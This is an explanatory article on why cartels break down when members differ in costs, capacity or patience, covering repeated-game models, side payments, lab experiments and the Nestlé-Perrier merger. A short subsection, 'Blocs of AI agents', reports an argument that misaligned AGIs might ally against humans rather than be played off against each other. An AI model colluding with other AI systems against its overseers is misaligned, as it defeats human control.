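# Unequal members and shifting strength as causes of cartel breakdown

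## What holds a cartel together, and where do differences between members enter?

A cartel is a group of independent parties that restrict competition among themselves for joint gain. The members are usually firms that agree to keep prices high or output low, though governments of countries that export oil, coffee or tin have also formed cartels. Members can rarely enforce their agreement in court, and in many countries it is illegal, so a cartel lasts only while its members prefer keeping the agreement to breaking it. Research only partly supports the view, generally held by economists, that cartels are harder to sustain when their members differ.

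Suppose two firms sell the same product to 100 buyers, each willing to pay up to $100 a month for one unit. A unit costs either firm $60 to make. If the firms compete on price, each undercuts the other until the price reaches $60 and neither earns a profit. If they agree to charge $100 and split the buyers equally, each earns $2,000 a month. Now the first firm builds a plant that makes the product for $10 a unit. Under the old agreement, its profit rises to $4,500. But if it cut its price to just under $60, which its rival cannot match without a loss, it would sell to all 100 buyers and earn almost $5,000 a month, so open competition is now better for it than the equal split. According to *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, the lower-cost firm in a market of this kind prefers a price war once the gap in unit costs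 exceeds half its own margin at the agreed price. Here the gap is $50 and half the margin is $45.

The old division between the two firms no longer works, but they still have plenty to gain from cooperating. If the lower-cost plant served every buyer at $100, they would earn $9,000 a month between them, compared with $5,000 under competition. Many ways of dividing the extra $4,000 would leave both better off.

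### Agreeing on a division

The members of a cartel have to agree on who gets what before they can deal with cheating. That bargain starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Before the new plant, the disagreement point was zero for both firms. Afterwards it is $5,000 for the first firm and still zero for the second, so the first firm has no reason to accept a deal that pays it less than $5,000.

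Most cartels divide their gains through quotas, which set the amount or share each member may produce or take. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) judged fixed market shares probably the most efficient defence against secret price cuts, because a firm that cannot enlarge its share gains nothing by charging less. But quotas are an inefficient way to pay a member with low costs. To match its $5,000, the first firm would need at least 56 of the 100 buyers. The other 44 would still buy units that cost $60 to make, and joint profit would be about $6,800 instead of $9,000.

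Side payments, which are transfers between members other than through their shares of output, allow a low-cost plant to supply the whole market while its owner compensates the idle rival. Dairies that rigged bids for school milk contracts in Florida paid fellow members not to bid, according to *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry* (Miklós-Thal, 2008). *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reports that in the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy acid the next year from a member that had sold less. Such payments leave records, which is a drawback for an illegal cartel.

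### Making each member prefer to keep it

Once the members have agreed, each chooses every period whether to keep the agreement. The standard analysis treats this as a repeated game, in which the same players meet again and again and can react to what happened before. A member that keeps the agreement receives its agreed payoff. Breaking it for immediate gain is called a deviation. A member that deviates earns more for one period, but the others then respond with a punishment, such as a price war, and it earns less from then on.

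The member weighs the gain now against the loss later using its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff received next period. A firm with δ = 0.9 values a dollar next period at 90 cents today, and a more patient firm has a higher δ. If a firm can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate R per period, its discount factor is 1/(1 + R).

The benchmark case has n identical firms that sell the same product, set prices and share the market equally. Call the monopoly profit per period Π. A firm that keeps the agreement earns Π/n in every period, and the present value of that stream is

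(Π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (Π/n) / (1 − δ).

A firm that shaves its price slightly takes every customer and earns the whole of Π, once. Competition then drives the price down to cost and it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which simplifies to δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest discount factor at which no member gains by breaking the agreement. It is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. Each additional firm reduces the agreed payoff per member but leaves the payoff from deviating unchanged. Market size drops out because Π multiplies both sides.

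These thresholds are low enough that two firms can sustain the monopoly price at any interest rate up to 100 per cent per period, and five firms at any rate up to 25 per cent. Eleven identical firms that set prices annually could just sustain it at 10 per cent a year. Yet Levenstein and Suslow surveyed a wide range of empirical studies and found average cartel lifetimes of only 3.7 to 10 years across their larger samples, with many cartels collapsing within a year.

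Part of the explanation is that a "period", the time a cheat can enjoy the gain before the others respond, may be long. Under Ivaldi and colleagues' formula for prices that stay fixed for several periods, two firms need a monthly discount factor of about 0.94 to sustain collusion if they can change prices only once a year, compared with 0.5 if they can change them every month. The benchmark also leaves out hidden prices, new entrants and any change in the members. It identifies when collusion is possible but does not predict that firms will manage to coordinate on it.

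A punishment works only if the other members would carry it out. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied the simplest one, a permanent return to ordinary competition. It is credible because no firm can do better by departing from competition on its own. Harsher punishments may exist, but none can push a member below its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. In the benchmark, the minmax payoff is zero, which is also what members earn under ordinary competition.

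Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that with two players, any feasible division that gives each of them more than the minmax payoff can be an equilibrium if both are patient enough. For larger groups the result needs an additional technical condition. So inequality alone seldom makes an agreement impossible for very patient members. But the theorem assumes that the players repeat the same game forever, and the game changes when one member is growing stronger.

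### Where differences enter

The benchmark is one case of a more general inequality. Let a be what a member earns per period under the agreement, d what it earns in the one period of deviation, and p what it earns per period during the punishment. The member keeps the agreement if

δ ≥ (d − a) / (d − p).

Setting a = Π/n, d = Π and p = 0 gives (n − 1)/n again. Each member has its own version of this condition, and the agreement holds only if every version is met.

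Unequal market shares are the easiest difference to analyse. If the firms are otherwise identical, a member with share s will keep to the agreement only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s, so the smallest member is most tempted to cheat. A firm with 30 per cent of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.7. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against giving this result much weight, because such firms would have little reason to accept unequal shares. Unequal shares usually reflect a deeper difference in costs or products.

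A cost advantage raises d, since the lower-cost firm earns more on each customer it takes from a rival, and it can raise p as well. With the figures from the opening example, the first firm has a = 4,500, d = 9,000 and p = 5,000 after it builds its plant. The inequality then holds only with a discount factor of at least 1.125, which no firm can have. This result depends on how rivals punish the firm. Miklós-Thal shows that they can credibly hold even the lowest-cost firm to its minmax payoff of zero by pricing at that firm's cost instead of their own. With p = 0 in the same example, the threshold falls back to 0.5, its value when the firms were identical.

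A threat can keep the low-cost firm in an equal split, but it does not explain why the firm would have accepted that split when it could earn $5,000 without any agreement. Miklós-Thal acknowledges that firms could be stuck in an equilibrium where some earn less than they would without collusion. Harsher punishment can therefore solve the enforcement problem without settling the bargain over shares.

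Capacity also affects both d and p. Suppose each of two equal firms can serve at most 70 of the 100 buyers. A firm that undercuts the agreed price gains only 20 customers on top of its 50, but its rival cannot take them all away, because 30 buyers will have nowhere else to go. Measured in customers at the full price, a = 50, d = 70 and p = 30, and the threshold is again 0.5. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, find that the two effects cancel for equal firms as long as no firm's rivals can cover the whole market without it. They no longer cancel if capacity moves from one firm to the other, because the larger firm can take more customers by undercutting and its smaller rival can take fewer in retaliation.

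Differences in patience change the discount factor δ, the weight a firm puts on the future, but not the three payoffs. In the benchmark market, a firm with a δ of 0.4 will not keep to the agreement for half the market, but it will for 60 per cent, provided the other firm is patient enough to accept 40 per cent.

Growth can change every term after the members agree. If the whole market grows at a steady rate, collusion becomes easier because future profits are larger relative to today's gain. Growth of 10 per cent per period lowers the two-firm threshold from 0.5 to about 0.45, as long as no new firms enter. Growth in one member's strength can instead raise that member's punishment payoff. The first firm's payoff under punishment went from zero to $5,000 on the day its plant opened, and no promise it made beforehand changes what it prefers afterwards.

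The prospect of a drastic innovation can weaken a cartel before the innovation occurs. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms, either of which may find an innovation that drives the other out of the market. If the chance that one of them succeeds is ρ in each period, the critical discount factor becomes 1/(2(1 − ρ)). It is 0.625 at ρ = 0.2, and collusion is impossible when ρ is 0.5 or higher. The innovator gains the market whether or not it has cheated, so the chance of winning it gives neither firm a reason to keep to the agreement. And because the shared profits will probably end soon, the firms have less to lose from a price war.

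### Secret cheating, open exit and failure to renew

Cartels break down in different ways, and differences between members matter more in some than in others. One way is secret cheating, in which a member claims to comply while cutting prices or exceeding its quota. Stigler made this the central problem of collusion and treated it as a question of information. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a rival hears about any one secret discount, a firm that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and with 1,000 customers discovery is nearly certain. Cheating is therefore most profitable where a few large buyers account for most sales.

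A member leaves a cartel openly because it expects to do better outside, or because the others have lost the power to punish it. Levenstein and Suslow describe how Dow Chemical, the American member of an international bromine agreement, began selling in regions reserved for German producers as soon as it was clear that wartime conditions kept the Germans from exporting, and so from retaliating. The firm with the $10 plant is in a similar position if it faces only ordinary competition.

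A cartel can end through failure to renew, without any member breaching the agreement. The agreement expires, or a change in the market forces the members to reopen it, and they cannot agree on new terms. In Britain before the Second World War, cartel agreements most often ran for three to five years, and members rarely renewed one without substantial changes to its organisation or penalties. At each renewal the members bargain again over the division of gains, and their disagreement point (what each would get without an agreement) may have changed since the last one.

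Levenstein and Suslow's case studies of fifty cartel episodes in nineteen industries are the nearest evidence on how often each kind of breakdown occurs, though no one has counted breakdowns in exactly these categories. Cheating ended three of the cartel episodes. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter and troubled virtually every cartel, while entry by outsiders disrupted just over a third. Levenstein and Suslow chose the cases for the quality of the research rather than at random, and broader samples are hard to compare because they often group cheating with disagreement over shares. If the cases are roughly typical, Stigler's emphasis on secret price cuts was misplaced, and the division of gains deserves more attention. A price war does not reliably show which kind of breakdown has occurred. When firms cannot see each other's sales, a slump in demand looks much like cheating, and a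 temporary price war may be how the cartel deters cheating.

### Blocs of AI agents

Writers on AI safety have raised the possibility of a cartel-like group made up of AI agents. In this hypothetical bloc, agents with different goals would act together to improve their terms against outsiders, including humans. The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* starts from a situation in which several artificial general intelligences, AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, exist at the same time and have goals that differ from humanity's and from one another's. One proposal for keeping such systems in check is to play them off against each other, so that each has more to gain by siding with humans than with its peers. The essay argues that they might ally anyway. Such an alliance would have gains to divide, and its members might improve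 at different rates, but their payoffs need not resemble those of firms. For an AI agent, the disagreement point might be a separate bargain with humans, and it is unclear what would take the place of a price war.

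## Who gets to produce when members' costs differ?

When unit costs are constant, a cartel earns most if its lowest-cost member serves the whole market and pays the others to stay idle. Miklós-Thal notes that the economist Joe Bain argued in 1948 that a cartel with unequal costs cannot maximise its joint profit without such payments. Without them, the cartel must let high-cost members produce something, or they will undercut the agreed price. Each unit they make then costs more than it would have if the lowest-cost member had made it.

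In the previous section's example every buyer would pay up to $100, so the two firms had no reason to disagree about the price. Suppose instead that buyers take 10 − p units per period when the price is p dollars. An efficient firm makes the product for $2 a unit and a high-cost firm for $4. At a price of $6 buyers take four units, and supplying all four would earn the efficient firm $16 per period, or the high-cost firm $8.

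Together the two firms can earn at most $16, and only if the efficient firm sells all four units. Under price competition the efficient firm charges just under $4, sells six units and earns $12, while the high-cost firm sells nothing. An even split at $6 would give the efficient firm $8 and the high-cost firm $4, a joint profit no higher than what the efficient firm earns alone under competition. At this price the efficient firm rejects any share below three quarters, because it would earn less than $12. At three quarters it earns $12 and the high-cost firm earns $2.

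A large cost advantage leaves the efficient firm with little to gain from a cartel. If both firms had costs of $2, colluding could raise each firm's profit from nothing to $8. If the rival's costs are $4 instead, the efficient firm's profit can rise from $12 to at most $16, and if they are $5, it already earns $15 under competition. Richard Schmalensee reached a similar conclusion in 1987 for firms that compete by choosing quantities. Lechner (2017) works through Schmalensee's calculations in detail in *Competition vs. Collusion with asymmetric costs in Cournot Duopoly*.

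### Members also want different prices

The low-cost firm prefers a price of $6 and the high-cost firm prefers $7, because a firm that earns less on each sale loses less when a higher price drives buyers away. Harrington (1991), in *The Determination of Price and Output Quotas in a Heterogeneous Cartel*, found that the best price for a cartel whose members' costs differ is above the price the low-cost firm would set as a monopolist.

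In the example, if the price rises from $6 to $6.20, the value of the whole market falls from $16 to $15.96 for the efficient firm but rises from $8 to $8.36 for the high-cost firm. Both firms can therefore gain if the efficient firm accepts the higher price in return for a slightly larger share.

Harrington used the Nash bargaining solution to choose among the possible agreements. It picks the terms that maximise the product of the members' gains over what each would earn without an agreement. For very patient firms in the example, the solution is a price of about $6.21 and 88 per cent of the market for the efficient firm, which earns about $14 while the high-cost firm earns about $1.

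Harrington also found that once the cost gap is large enough, a further rise in the high-cost firm's cost lowers the agreed price. In this example, the bargained price is about $6.17 when the high-cost firm's unit cost is $3, $6.21 when it is $4 and $6.15 when it is $5. As its cost rises, the high-cost firm wants a higher price, but the low-cost firm would do better without an agreement, so it can bargain for a price closer to the one it prefers.

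Firms can avoid this disagreement by dividing customers instead of output. Lechner lists Schmalensee's four ways to collude: market division, side payments, quotas at a common price, and equal proportional cuts in output. If the efficient firm serves three quarters of the buyers at $6 and the high-cost firm serves the rest at $7, the efficient firm earns $12, the same as under quotas at $6, and the high-cost firm earns $2.25 instead of $2. The arrangement works only if the buyers paying $7 cannot switch to the cheaper seller.

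Taking turns has a similar effect. Miklós-Thal shows that two firms with a discount factor of about 0.62 can sustain an arrangement in which they alternate serving the whole market, each at its own preferred price. In the example, though, strict alternation would pay the efficient firm only about $9 a period on average at a discount factor of 0.75, so it would insist on more than half the turns.

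### How patient the firms must be

Suppose the firms charge $6, the efficient firm has a share s of the market, and any deviation leads to ordinary competition forever. By undercutting slightly, the efficient firm earns 16 once and 12 in every later period. It keeps to the agreement if

16s / (1 − δ) ≥ 16 + 12δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to s ≥ 1 − δ/4.

The high-cost firm can take 8 once and earns nothing afterwards, so it keeps to the agreement if

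8(1 − s) / (1 − δ) ≥ 8, which simplifies to s ≤ δ.

A share can satisfy both conditions only if 1 − δ/4 ≤ δ, so the discount factor must be at least 0.8. If both firms had the same costs, 0.5 would be enough. At 0.8 the only share that works is 80 per cent, and at 0.9 any share from 77.5 to 90 per cent works. Changing the price does not help, because the threshold is lowest at $6.

The market split that the firms would bargain for may be harder to sustain than the one that minimises the temptation to undercut. The Nash bargain leaves the high-cost firm with 12 per cent of the market, and with so small a share, it will undercut unless its discount factor is at least 0.88.

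### Harsher punishments, and an objection to them

The threshold rises to 0.8 because the efficient firm still earns $12 a period after it cheats. Miklós-Thal proposes a harsher punishment that removes this profit. If the efficient firm deviates, both firms charge $2, the efficient firm's own cost, from then on. At equal prices, all buyers go to the efficient firm, which earns nothing. The high-cost firm makes no sales, so it loses nothing by pricing below its cost. If the high-cost firm deviates instead, both charge $4, and the efficient firm earns $12 a period while the high-cost firm earns nothing.

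Neither firm can gain by deviating alone from either punishment. The efficient firm's condition becomes s ≥ 1 − δ and the high-cost firm's remains s ≤ δ, so the threshold for δ falls back to 0.5.

The objection is that charging $2 is weakly dominated for the high-cost firm, meaning that some other price would never earn it less and would sometimes earn it more. If the efficient firm charged more than $2, the high-cost firm would attract customers and lose $2 on every unit. Charging $4 avoids that risk. Economists commonly dismiss equilibria of this kind as implausible.

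Miklós-Thal has two replies. With three or more firms, the others can take turns holding the price down, so no single firm plays a dominated strategy in every period. With two firms, the below-cost pricing can be limited to a short, severe price war, which the high-cost firm joins because it gains from the collusion that follows.

For example, with a discount factor of 0.8 and a three-quarters share for the efficient firm, three periods at a price of about $0.65 would be enough. The efficient firm would lose about $12.60 in each period, and these losses together would cancel the present value of its later profits. If it refused to take the losses, the price war would start again. This reply answers the technical objection, but it requires a firm that has just broken one agreement to accept a schedule of losses under another.

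The threshold of 0.5 also depends on an even split, which the efficient firm has no reason to accept. If it must earn at least $12, it needs a share of at least 0.75, which the high-cost firm accepts only if its discount factor is 0.75 or more. Harsher punishment then lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.75, a much smaller reduction than in the headline result.

Miklós-Thal claims only that *some* collusion is as easy as with equal costs. Efficient collusion, in which no other price and share would help one firm without hurting the other, is still harder. If both firms produce, efficient collusion requires a price above $6. An efficient firm that deviates can then gain both by taking its rival's customers and by moving the price back to the level it prefers. The effect is slight in the example, where the threshold is about 0.506.

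### Paying a member not to produce

With side payments, a cost difference can make a cartel easier to sustain. In Miklós-Thal's version, the efficient firm serves the whole market at $6 and pays its rival part of the $16 profit. The efficient firm could refuse to pay and keep all $16 once. The high-cost firm could undercut it and earn $8 once, but would lose the payment.

Under the harshest punishments, the efficient firm must keep at least 16(1 − δ) per period and the high-cost firm must receive at least 8(1 − δ). Both amounts must come out of the $16, so δ must be at least one third. With equal costs the threshold would be 0.5, because a cheating rival could earn $16 instead of $8. The high-cost firm has less reason to break away because the agreement gives it part of a profit it could not earn with its own plant.

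This result also depends on harsh punishment. If cheating leads only to ordinary competition, side payments lower the threshold at $6 from 0.8 to about 0.67, which is still above the threshold of 0.5 for equal firms.

| Lowest discount factor that sustains a price of $6 | Without side payments | With side payments |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs of $2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Costs of $2 and $4, ordinary competition after cheating | 0.80 | 0.67 |
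| Costs of $2 and $4, harshest punishment | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The same, if the efficient firm must earn at least $12 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Cartel members have compensated one another despite the legal risk. The lysine and citric acid cartels settled excess sales through purchases between members. An undercover detective who posed as an executive in New York's trash-hauling cartel paid more than $790,000 in association dues and compensation to other haulers.

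The efficient firm could also license its technology to its rival, which narrows the cost gap and provides an ordinary commercial reason for payments between them. Sen, Minocha and Dutta (2022) find that the scope for a stable cartel is the same whether the licence charges a fixed fee, a royalty or both.

Firms can sometimes compensate each other with future market share. *Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) studies firms whose costs vary from period to period, with each firm knowing only its own. A firm with high costs today gives up sales in return for a larger expected share later. If the firms are patient enough, they can earn as much as a cartel that always produces at the lowest available cost. This works because each firm sometimes has the lowest cost. If the same firm always does, compensating its rival with future sales just means that the higher-cost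 firm produces later instead of now.

### Why the studies disagree

Many studies of unequal costs assume that firms choose quantities and the price adjusts until buyers take everything on offer. Competition is milder under this assumption, and in the running example the efficient firm would earn about $11.10 and the high-cost firm about $1.80 without any agreement. An agreement that closes the high-cost firm's plant without compensation therefore makes that firm worse off at any discount factor.

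This explains much of the conflict between two results that Guigou and de Lamirande (2015) compare in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*. Rothschild (1999) assumed that firms maximise joint profit and punish cheating with permanent competition, and found that cost differences hinder collusion. Collie (2004) replaced joint-profit maximisation with Friedman's rule of balanced temptation, under which firms adjust their shares until each has the same critical discount factor, and found that cost differences help collusion.

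If the firms in the example choose quantities and apply this rule to the efficient agreements, they settle on a price of about $6.39 and give the efficient firm a 74 per cent share. The threshold is about 0.54, compared with 0.53 for equal firms. Balancing the temptations removes nearly all the handicap in this case, but it does not produce the advantage that Collie found.

Guigou and de Lamirande applied the same rule to a different kind of inequality. In their model, two managers are paid for relative performance, so each dislikes the other firm's profits, but to a different degree. They found that a bigger difference between the managers makes collusion easier when the average strength of this incentive stays the same.

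Another way to accommodate a high-cost member is to collude less. Escrihuela-Villar (2012), in *Partial collusion in an asymmetric duopoly*, models two firms whose unit costs rise with output, so even a full cartel would keep both plants running. When choosing its output, each firm gives its rival's profit a weight α between 0 (ordinary competition) and 1 (full joint-profit maximisation).

When the punishment is permanent competition, the threshold discount factor for full collusion (α = 1) is 0.51 for equal firms and 0.86 when one firm's cost parameter is 40 per cent higher than the other's. Full collusion is impossible once the gap exceeds about 55 per cent. But the firms can sustain partial collusion (α = 0.5) with a discount factor of 0.65 even when one firm's cost parameter is double the other's.

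Escrihuela-Villar and Gutiérrez-Hita (2018), in *Imperfect collusion in an asymmetric duopoly*, extend the result by showing that firms with any discount factor can hold output at least somewhat below the competitive level. More collusion shifts production towards the efficient firm, which always benefits. The high-cost firm limits how far collusion can go, because beyond some point it loses more from producing less than it gains from the higher price.

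The option of colluding only a little depends on firms competing on quantity. When firms set prices and cannot make side payments, two firms with a discount factor below 0.5 cannot sustain any price above the high-cost firm's cost, because a cheat can take the entire market by undercutting even a slightly raised price.

Escrihuela-Villar and Gutiérrez-Hita cite earlier empirical work which found that some real cartels included members with costs more than 50 per cent above those of the low-cost members, but that cartels of similar-sized firms were better at raising prices.

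### What people did in a laboratory

In 1992 Charles Mason, Owen Phillips and Clifford Nowell published an experiment that compared equal and unequal pairs. Mason (2018) reanalysed the data in *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric*. Each participant chose an output every period from a table of payoffs, and monitors carried the choices on slips of paper to an anonymous partner in another room. Partners stayed together for at least 35 periods, after which each period had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which mimics a discount factor of 0.8.

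In 19 pairs both players had zero production costs. In the other 25 pairs one player had zero costs and the other paid 0.5 per unit. The market price was 4 minus one twenty-fourth of total output. Two players with zero costs would each produce 32 units under ordinary competition and 24 if they maximised joint profit. On average, players in the equal-cost pairs chose an output between these levels, though closer to 32.

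The unequal pairs cooperated less than the equal pairs. Under competition, the low-cost player would have produced 36 units and the high-cost player 24. Mason estimated long-run outputs of 33.2 and 24.5, so only the low-cost player cut output. At those outputs, the low-cost player earns about 53 per period, slightly less than the 54 it would earn under competition, while the high-cost player earns about 27 instead of 24.

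The failure probably arose because the players did not agree on a division, which they had to do without side payments. Impatience does not explain it, because with balanced temptations a discount factor of about 0.53, well below the experiment's 0.8, would sustain efficient collusion in either group.

Mason's model predicts that the low-cost player will hold out for more than a proportional share, but in the experiment the high-cost players negotiated harder. He notes that this pattern resembles theories in which people care how their earnings compare with another player's. Such concerns may matter less to firms than to people in a laboratory, although Mason points out that U.S. Steel followed a scheme that let its smaller rivals gain market share for decades.

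## How does unequal capacity change temptation and punishment?

A firm's spare capacity limits what it can gain by undercutting an agreed price, and its rivals' capacity limits how severely they can punish it. These effects can cancel out for two equal firms, as the first section showed.

Compte and colleagues analyzed the case of any number of firms of different sizes. In their model, M buyers each want one unit and will pay up to $1 for it. Production costs nothing up to each firm's capacity, all firms have the same discount factor, and their total capacity K exceeds M. Buyers go to the cheapest seller first and move on to the next cheapest when that seller runs out. For now, assume no single firm's capacity exceeds M.

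If all the firms except the largest can together serve the market, a price war leaves every firm with nothing. A firm with capacity k and an agreed share of a customers earns a per period under the agreement, or k once if it undercuts. By the general condition in the first section, it keeps to the agreement if

δ ≥ 1 − a/k.

The firm with the lowest ratio of share to capacity is the most tempted, so it sets the threshold for the whole cartel. (The working paper prints "max" here, but the inequality requires the minimum.) That firm's ratio can rise only if it takes customers from another member. The lowest ratio is therefore highest when all the ratios are equal, that is, when shares are proportional to capacity. Every member then sells the same fraction of what it could make, M/K, and the critical discount factor is 1 − M/K. With 100 buyers and three firms that can each serve 50, that factor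 is 0.33.

### When the smaller members cannot cover the market

If the same total capacity of 150 is instead divided into 30, 40 and 80, the two smaller firms can serve only 70 buyers, so the largest can always charge $1 and sell to the other 30. Its minmax payoff is therefore $30. Under ordinary competition it would never charge less than 37.5 cents, because selling all 80 units at that price also earns $30. Its rivals can sell everything they make at just under 37.5 cents, so a price war is milder for them too.

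For this case, Compte and colleagues studied agreements that keep each firm's share of sales constant, even during a price war. The lowest possible threshold is then the largest firm's capacity divided by total capacity, or 80/150 = 0.53. The shares that achieve it are again proportional to capacity, at 20, 26.7 and 53.3 customers.

Proportional shares are less obviously the best choice here, because a bigger share for the largest firm would allow a harsher price war. With 53.3 customers, that firm falls to its minmax payoff of $30 when the average price is 56 cents. With 60 customers, it would not fall to that payoff until the average price reached 50 cents. But the smaller firms would then have fewer customers and more to gain by undercutting, so the threshold would rise to 0.6. The threshold would also rise to 0.6 if the largest firm had only 50 customers, because that firm would have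 more to gain by undercutting.

Firms might be able to punish each other more severely by varying their shares during a price war. Even then, the threshold could not fall below a bound that Compte and colleagues derive from the firms' minmax payoffs. For capacities of 30, 40 and 80, the bound is 0.42, well above the 0.33 that three equal firms need.

### When one member expands

In the earlier example, three equal firms each have capacity 50 and a third of the market. If one of them expands to 80, the other two can still serve all 100 buyers, so the larger firm would still earn nothing in a price war. But it can now take 80 customers by undercutting, instead of 50. The threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.58 if the shares stay equal, but only to 0.44 if the members move to shares proportional to capacity, with about 44 customers for the larger firm and 28 for each of the others.

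With a discount factor of 0.5, equal shares would last until the expanding firm's capacity reached about 67. Beyond that, the other two would have to give up customers or lose the agreement. If they gave up enough, the agreement could survive however large the firm became, because capacity beyond 100 would have no buyers. The smaller firms would never need to go below 25 customers each. With a discount factor of 0.6, the members could keep equal shares even after the expansion to 80.

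Garrod and Olczak (2017), in *Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Asymmetric Firms*, note that some real cartels have divided sales in proportion to capacity. This rule gives every member a reason to build a larger plant, because a larger plant brings a larger share. Compte and colleagues leave out this drawback because they take each firm's capacity as given. Oil quotas based on capacity create the same problem.

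### When inequality does no harm or helps

The expansion to 80 raised the threshold only because it added capacity. Three firms with capacities of 60 have the same total, 180, and the same threshold, 0.44. The way a given total is divided among the firms doesn't affect the threshold as long as the smaller firms can together supply the whole market and no firm's capacity exceeds market demand.

If the smaller firms cannot cover the market, the effect of added capacity on the threshold depends on which firm adds it. When the firms have capacities of 30, 40 and 80, another 10 units for the smallest firm lower the threshold from 0.53 to 0.50, while another 10 for the largest raise it to 0.56. If the number of buyers drops from 100 to 90, the threshold for capacities of 30, 40 and 80 stays at 0.53, but it rises from 0.33 to 0.40 for three firms with capacities of 50, any two of which can cover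 the market.

Inequality can make collusion easier if there are at least three firms and their total capacity is more than twice the size of the market. In a market of 100 units, three firms with capacities of 80 each need a discount factor of at least 0.58 to sustain collusion. If the same 240 units are divided into 50, 50 and 140, the threshold falls to 0.50. The largest firm can never sell more than 100 units, so its last 40 add nothing to its temptation to cheat, whereas smaller firms could use all 40 to undercut the cartel. Compte and colleagues show that the best distribution for collusion in this case gives the smaller firms just enough capacity to cover the market between them and leaves the rest to one large firm.

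Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2012) find in *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures* that moderate inequality can also help a cartel whose leaders must bear a fixed cost of organising it. The leaders can earn enough profit to cover that cost while the small firms still earn enough to stay in.

### Why the smallest firm can matter too

In Compte and colleagues' model, it makes no difference how the smaller firms divide a given capacity among themselves. Vasconcelos (2005), in *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, found that the smallest firm's size also matters when firms choose quantities and own unequal amounts of an asset that affects their costs. Collusion becomes harder if the largest firm grows or if the smallest firm shrinks. Kuhn (2004), in *The Coordinated Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Market*, used a related model in which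 firms differ in how many products they sell. In that model, transferring products to the largest firm lowers the price the firms can sustain.

The smallest firm also matters when firms cannot see each other's prices. Garrod and Olczak extended Compte and colleagues' model to a market in which demand fluctuates and each firm sees only its own prices and sales. With capacities of 30, 40 and 80, each rival loses 57 per cent of its sales if the largest firm cheats, but only 12.5 per cent if the smallest does, a loss that a slump could easily cause. To deter cheating by a small member, the others may have to start price wars after slumps in which nobody has cheated. These price wars are more frequent when the smallest firm has less capacity.

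A small firm may also prefer to stay outside the cartel. If three firms with capacities of 70, 70 and 10 collude and divide sales in proportion to capacity, the small one sells 6.7 units. Outside the cartel, it could slightly undercut the others and sell all 10. The large firms' sales would fall only from 46.7 to 45 each, so they would have little reason to start a price war.

Bos and Harrington modelled firms' choice of whether to join a cartel in 2010 and found that sufficiently small firms stay out. According to Garrod and Olczak, Bos and Harrington also showed that extra capacity for medium-sized firms can make collusion easier when only some firms in a market take part.

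### The Nestlé-Perrier merger

In early 1992 the Swiss food company Nestlé bid for Perrier, the largest supplier of bottled water in France. The only other national supplier was BSN, which owned Evian. On 30 January Nestlé agreed to sell Volvic, one of Perrier's main sources, to BSN if the bid succeeded.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 22 July 1992* (1992) objected to the merger with or without the sale of Volvic. The sale would have left two suppliers of similar size and capacity with a strong common interest in not competing, while without it Nestlé would have dominated the market alone, with about 53 per cent of sales by volume. The Commission approved the merger and the sale after Nestlé agreed to sell several brands and 3 billion litres of annual capacity to a third company.

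Compte and colleagues estimated the firms' capacities and calculated a threshold for each outcome. The last column of the table gives the profit their model implies if the firms compete.

| Outcome | Capacity relative to the market | Critical discount factor | Competitive profit as a share of monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | Perrier over 100%, Nestlé 34%, BSN 34% | 0.59 | 53% |
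| Merger without the Volvic sale | Nestlé over 100%, BSN 34% | 0.75 | 88% |
| Merger with the Volvic sale | Nestlé over 100%, BSN over 100% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Merger with the Volvic sale and a new third supplier | Nestlé over 100%, BSN over 100%, new firm 57% | 0.61 | 0% |

The planned sale of Volvic would have made collusion easier than under any other outcome, because it would have given BSN enough capacity to retaliate against Nestlé. Compte and colleagues suggest that this could have been an unstated reason for the plan, alongside the firms' wish to avoid creating a dominant position. They also argue that the Commission's solution was worse for competition than a merger without the Volvic sale would have been.

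The last column weakens that criticism. Without Volvic, BSN could have served only about a third of the market, and Nestlé could have charged the other buyers the full price without any collusion. Olczak (2009), in *Unilateral versus coordinated effects*, re-examined the merger assuming uncertain demand and showed that consumers can be better off with collusion that often breaks down than with one firm's lasting market power. On Compte and colleagues' figures, the Commission's solution also made collusion slightly harder and competition much tougher than before the merger.

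None of these thresholds is high. Firms that could respond to a price cut within a year would meet even the highest, 0.75, at any annual interest rate up to 33 per cent. The model therefore ranks the outcomes, which is all Compte and colleagues rely on, but it does not show that any of them would have prevented collusion.

The market before the merger is a reason for caution about how much unequal capacity protects buyers. Perrier's capacity was more than seven times that of either rival, yet the European Commission found that the list prices of the five leading still waters had risen in parallel since at least 1987, with no decreases. The three suppliers also received each other's monthly sales figures for every brand. The Commission did not conclude that they already held a dominant position together, but it noted that Nestlé and BSN had jointly opposed a rival bid for Perrier by Ifint,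 part of the Agnelli group. An outsider with Perrier's spare capacity might have become what merger authorities call a maverick.

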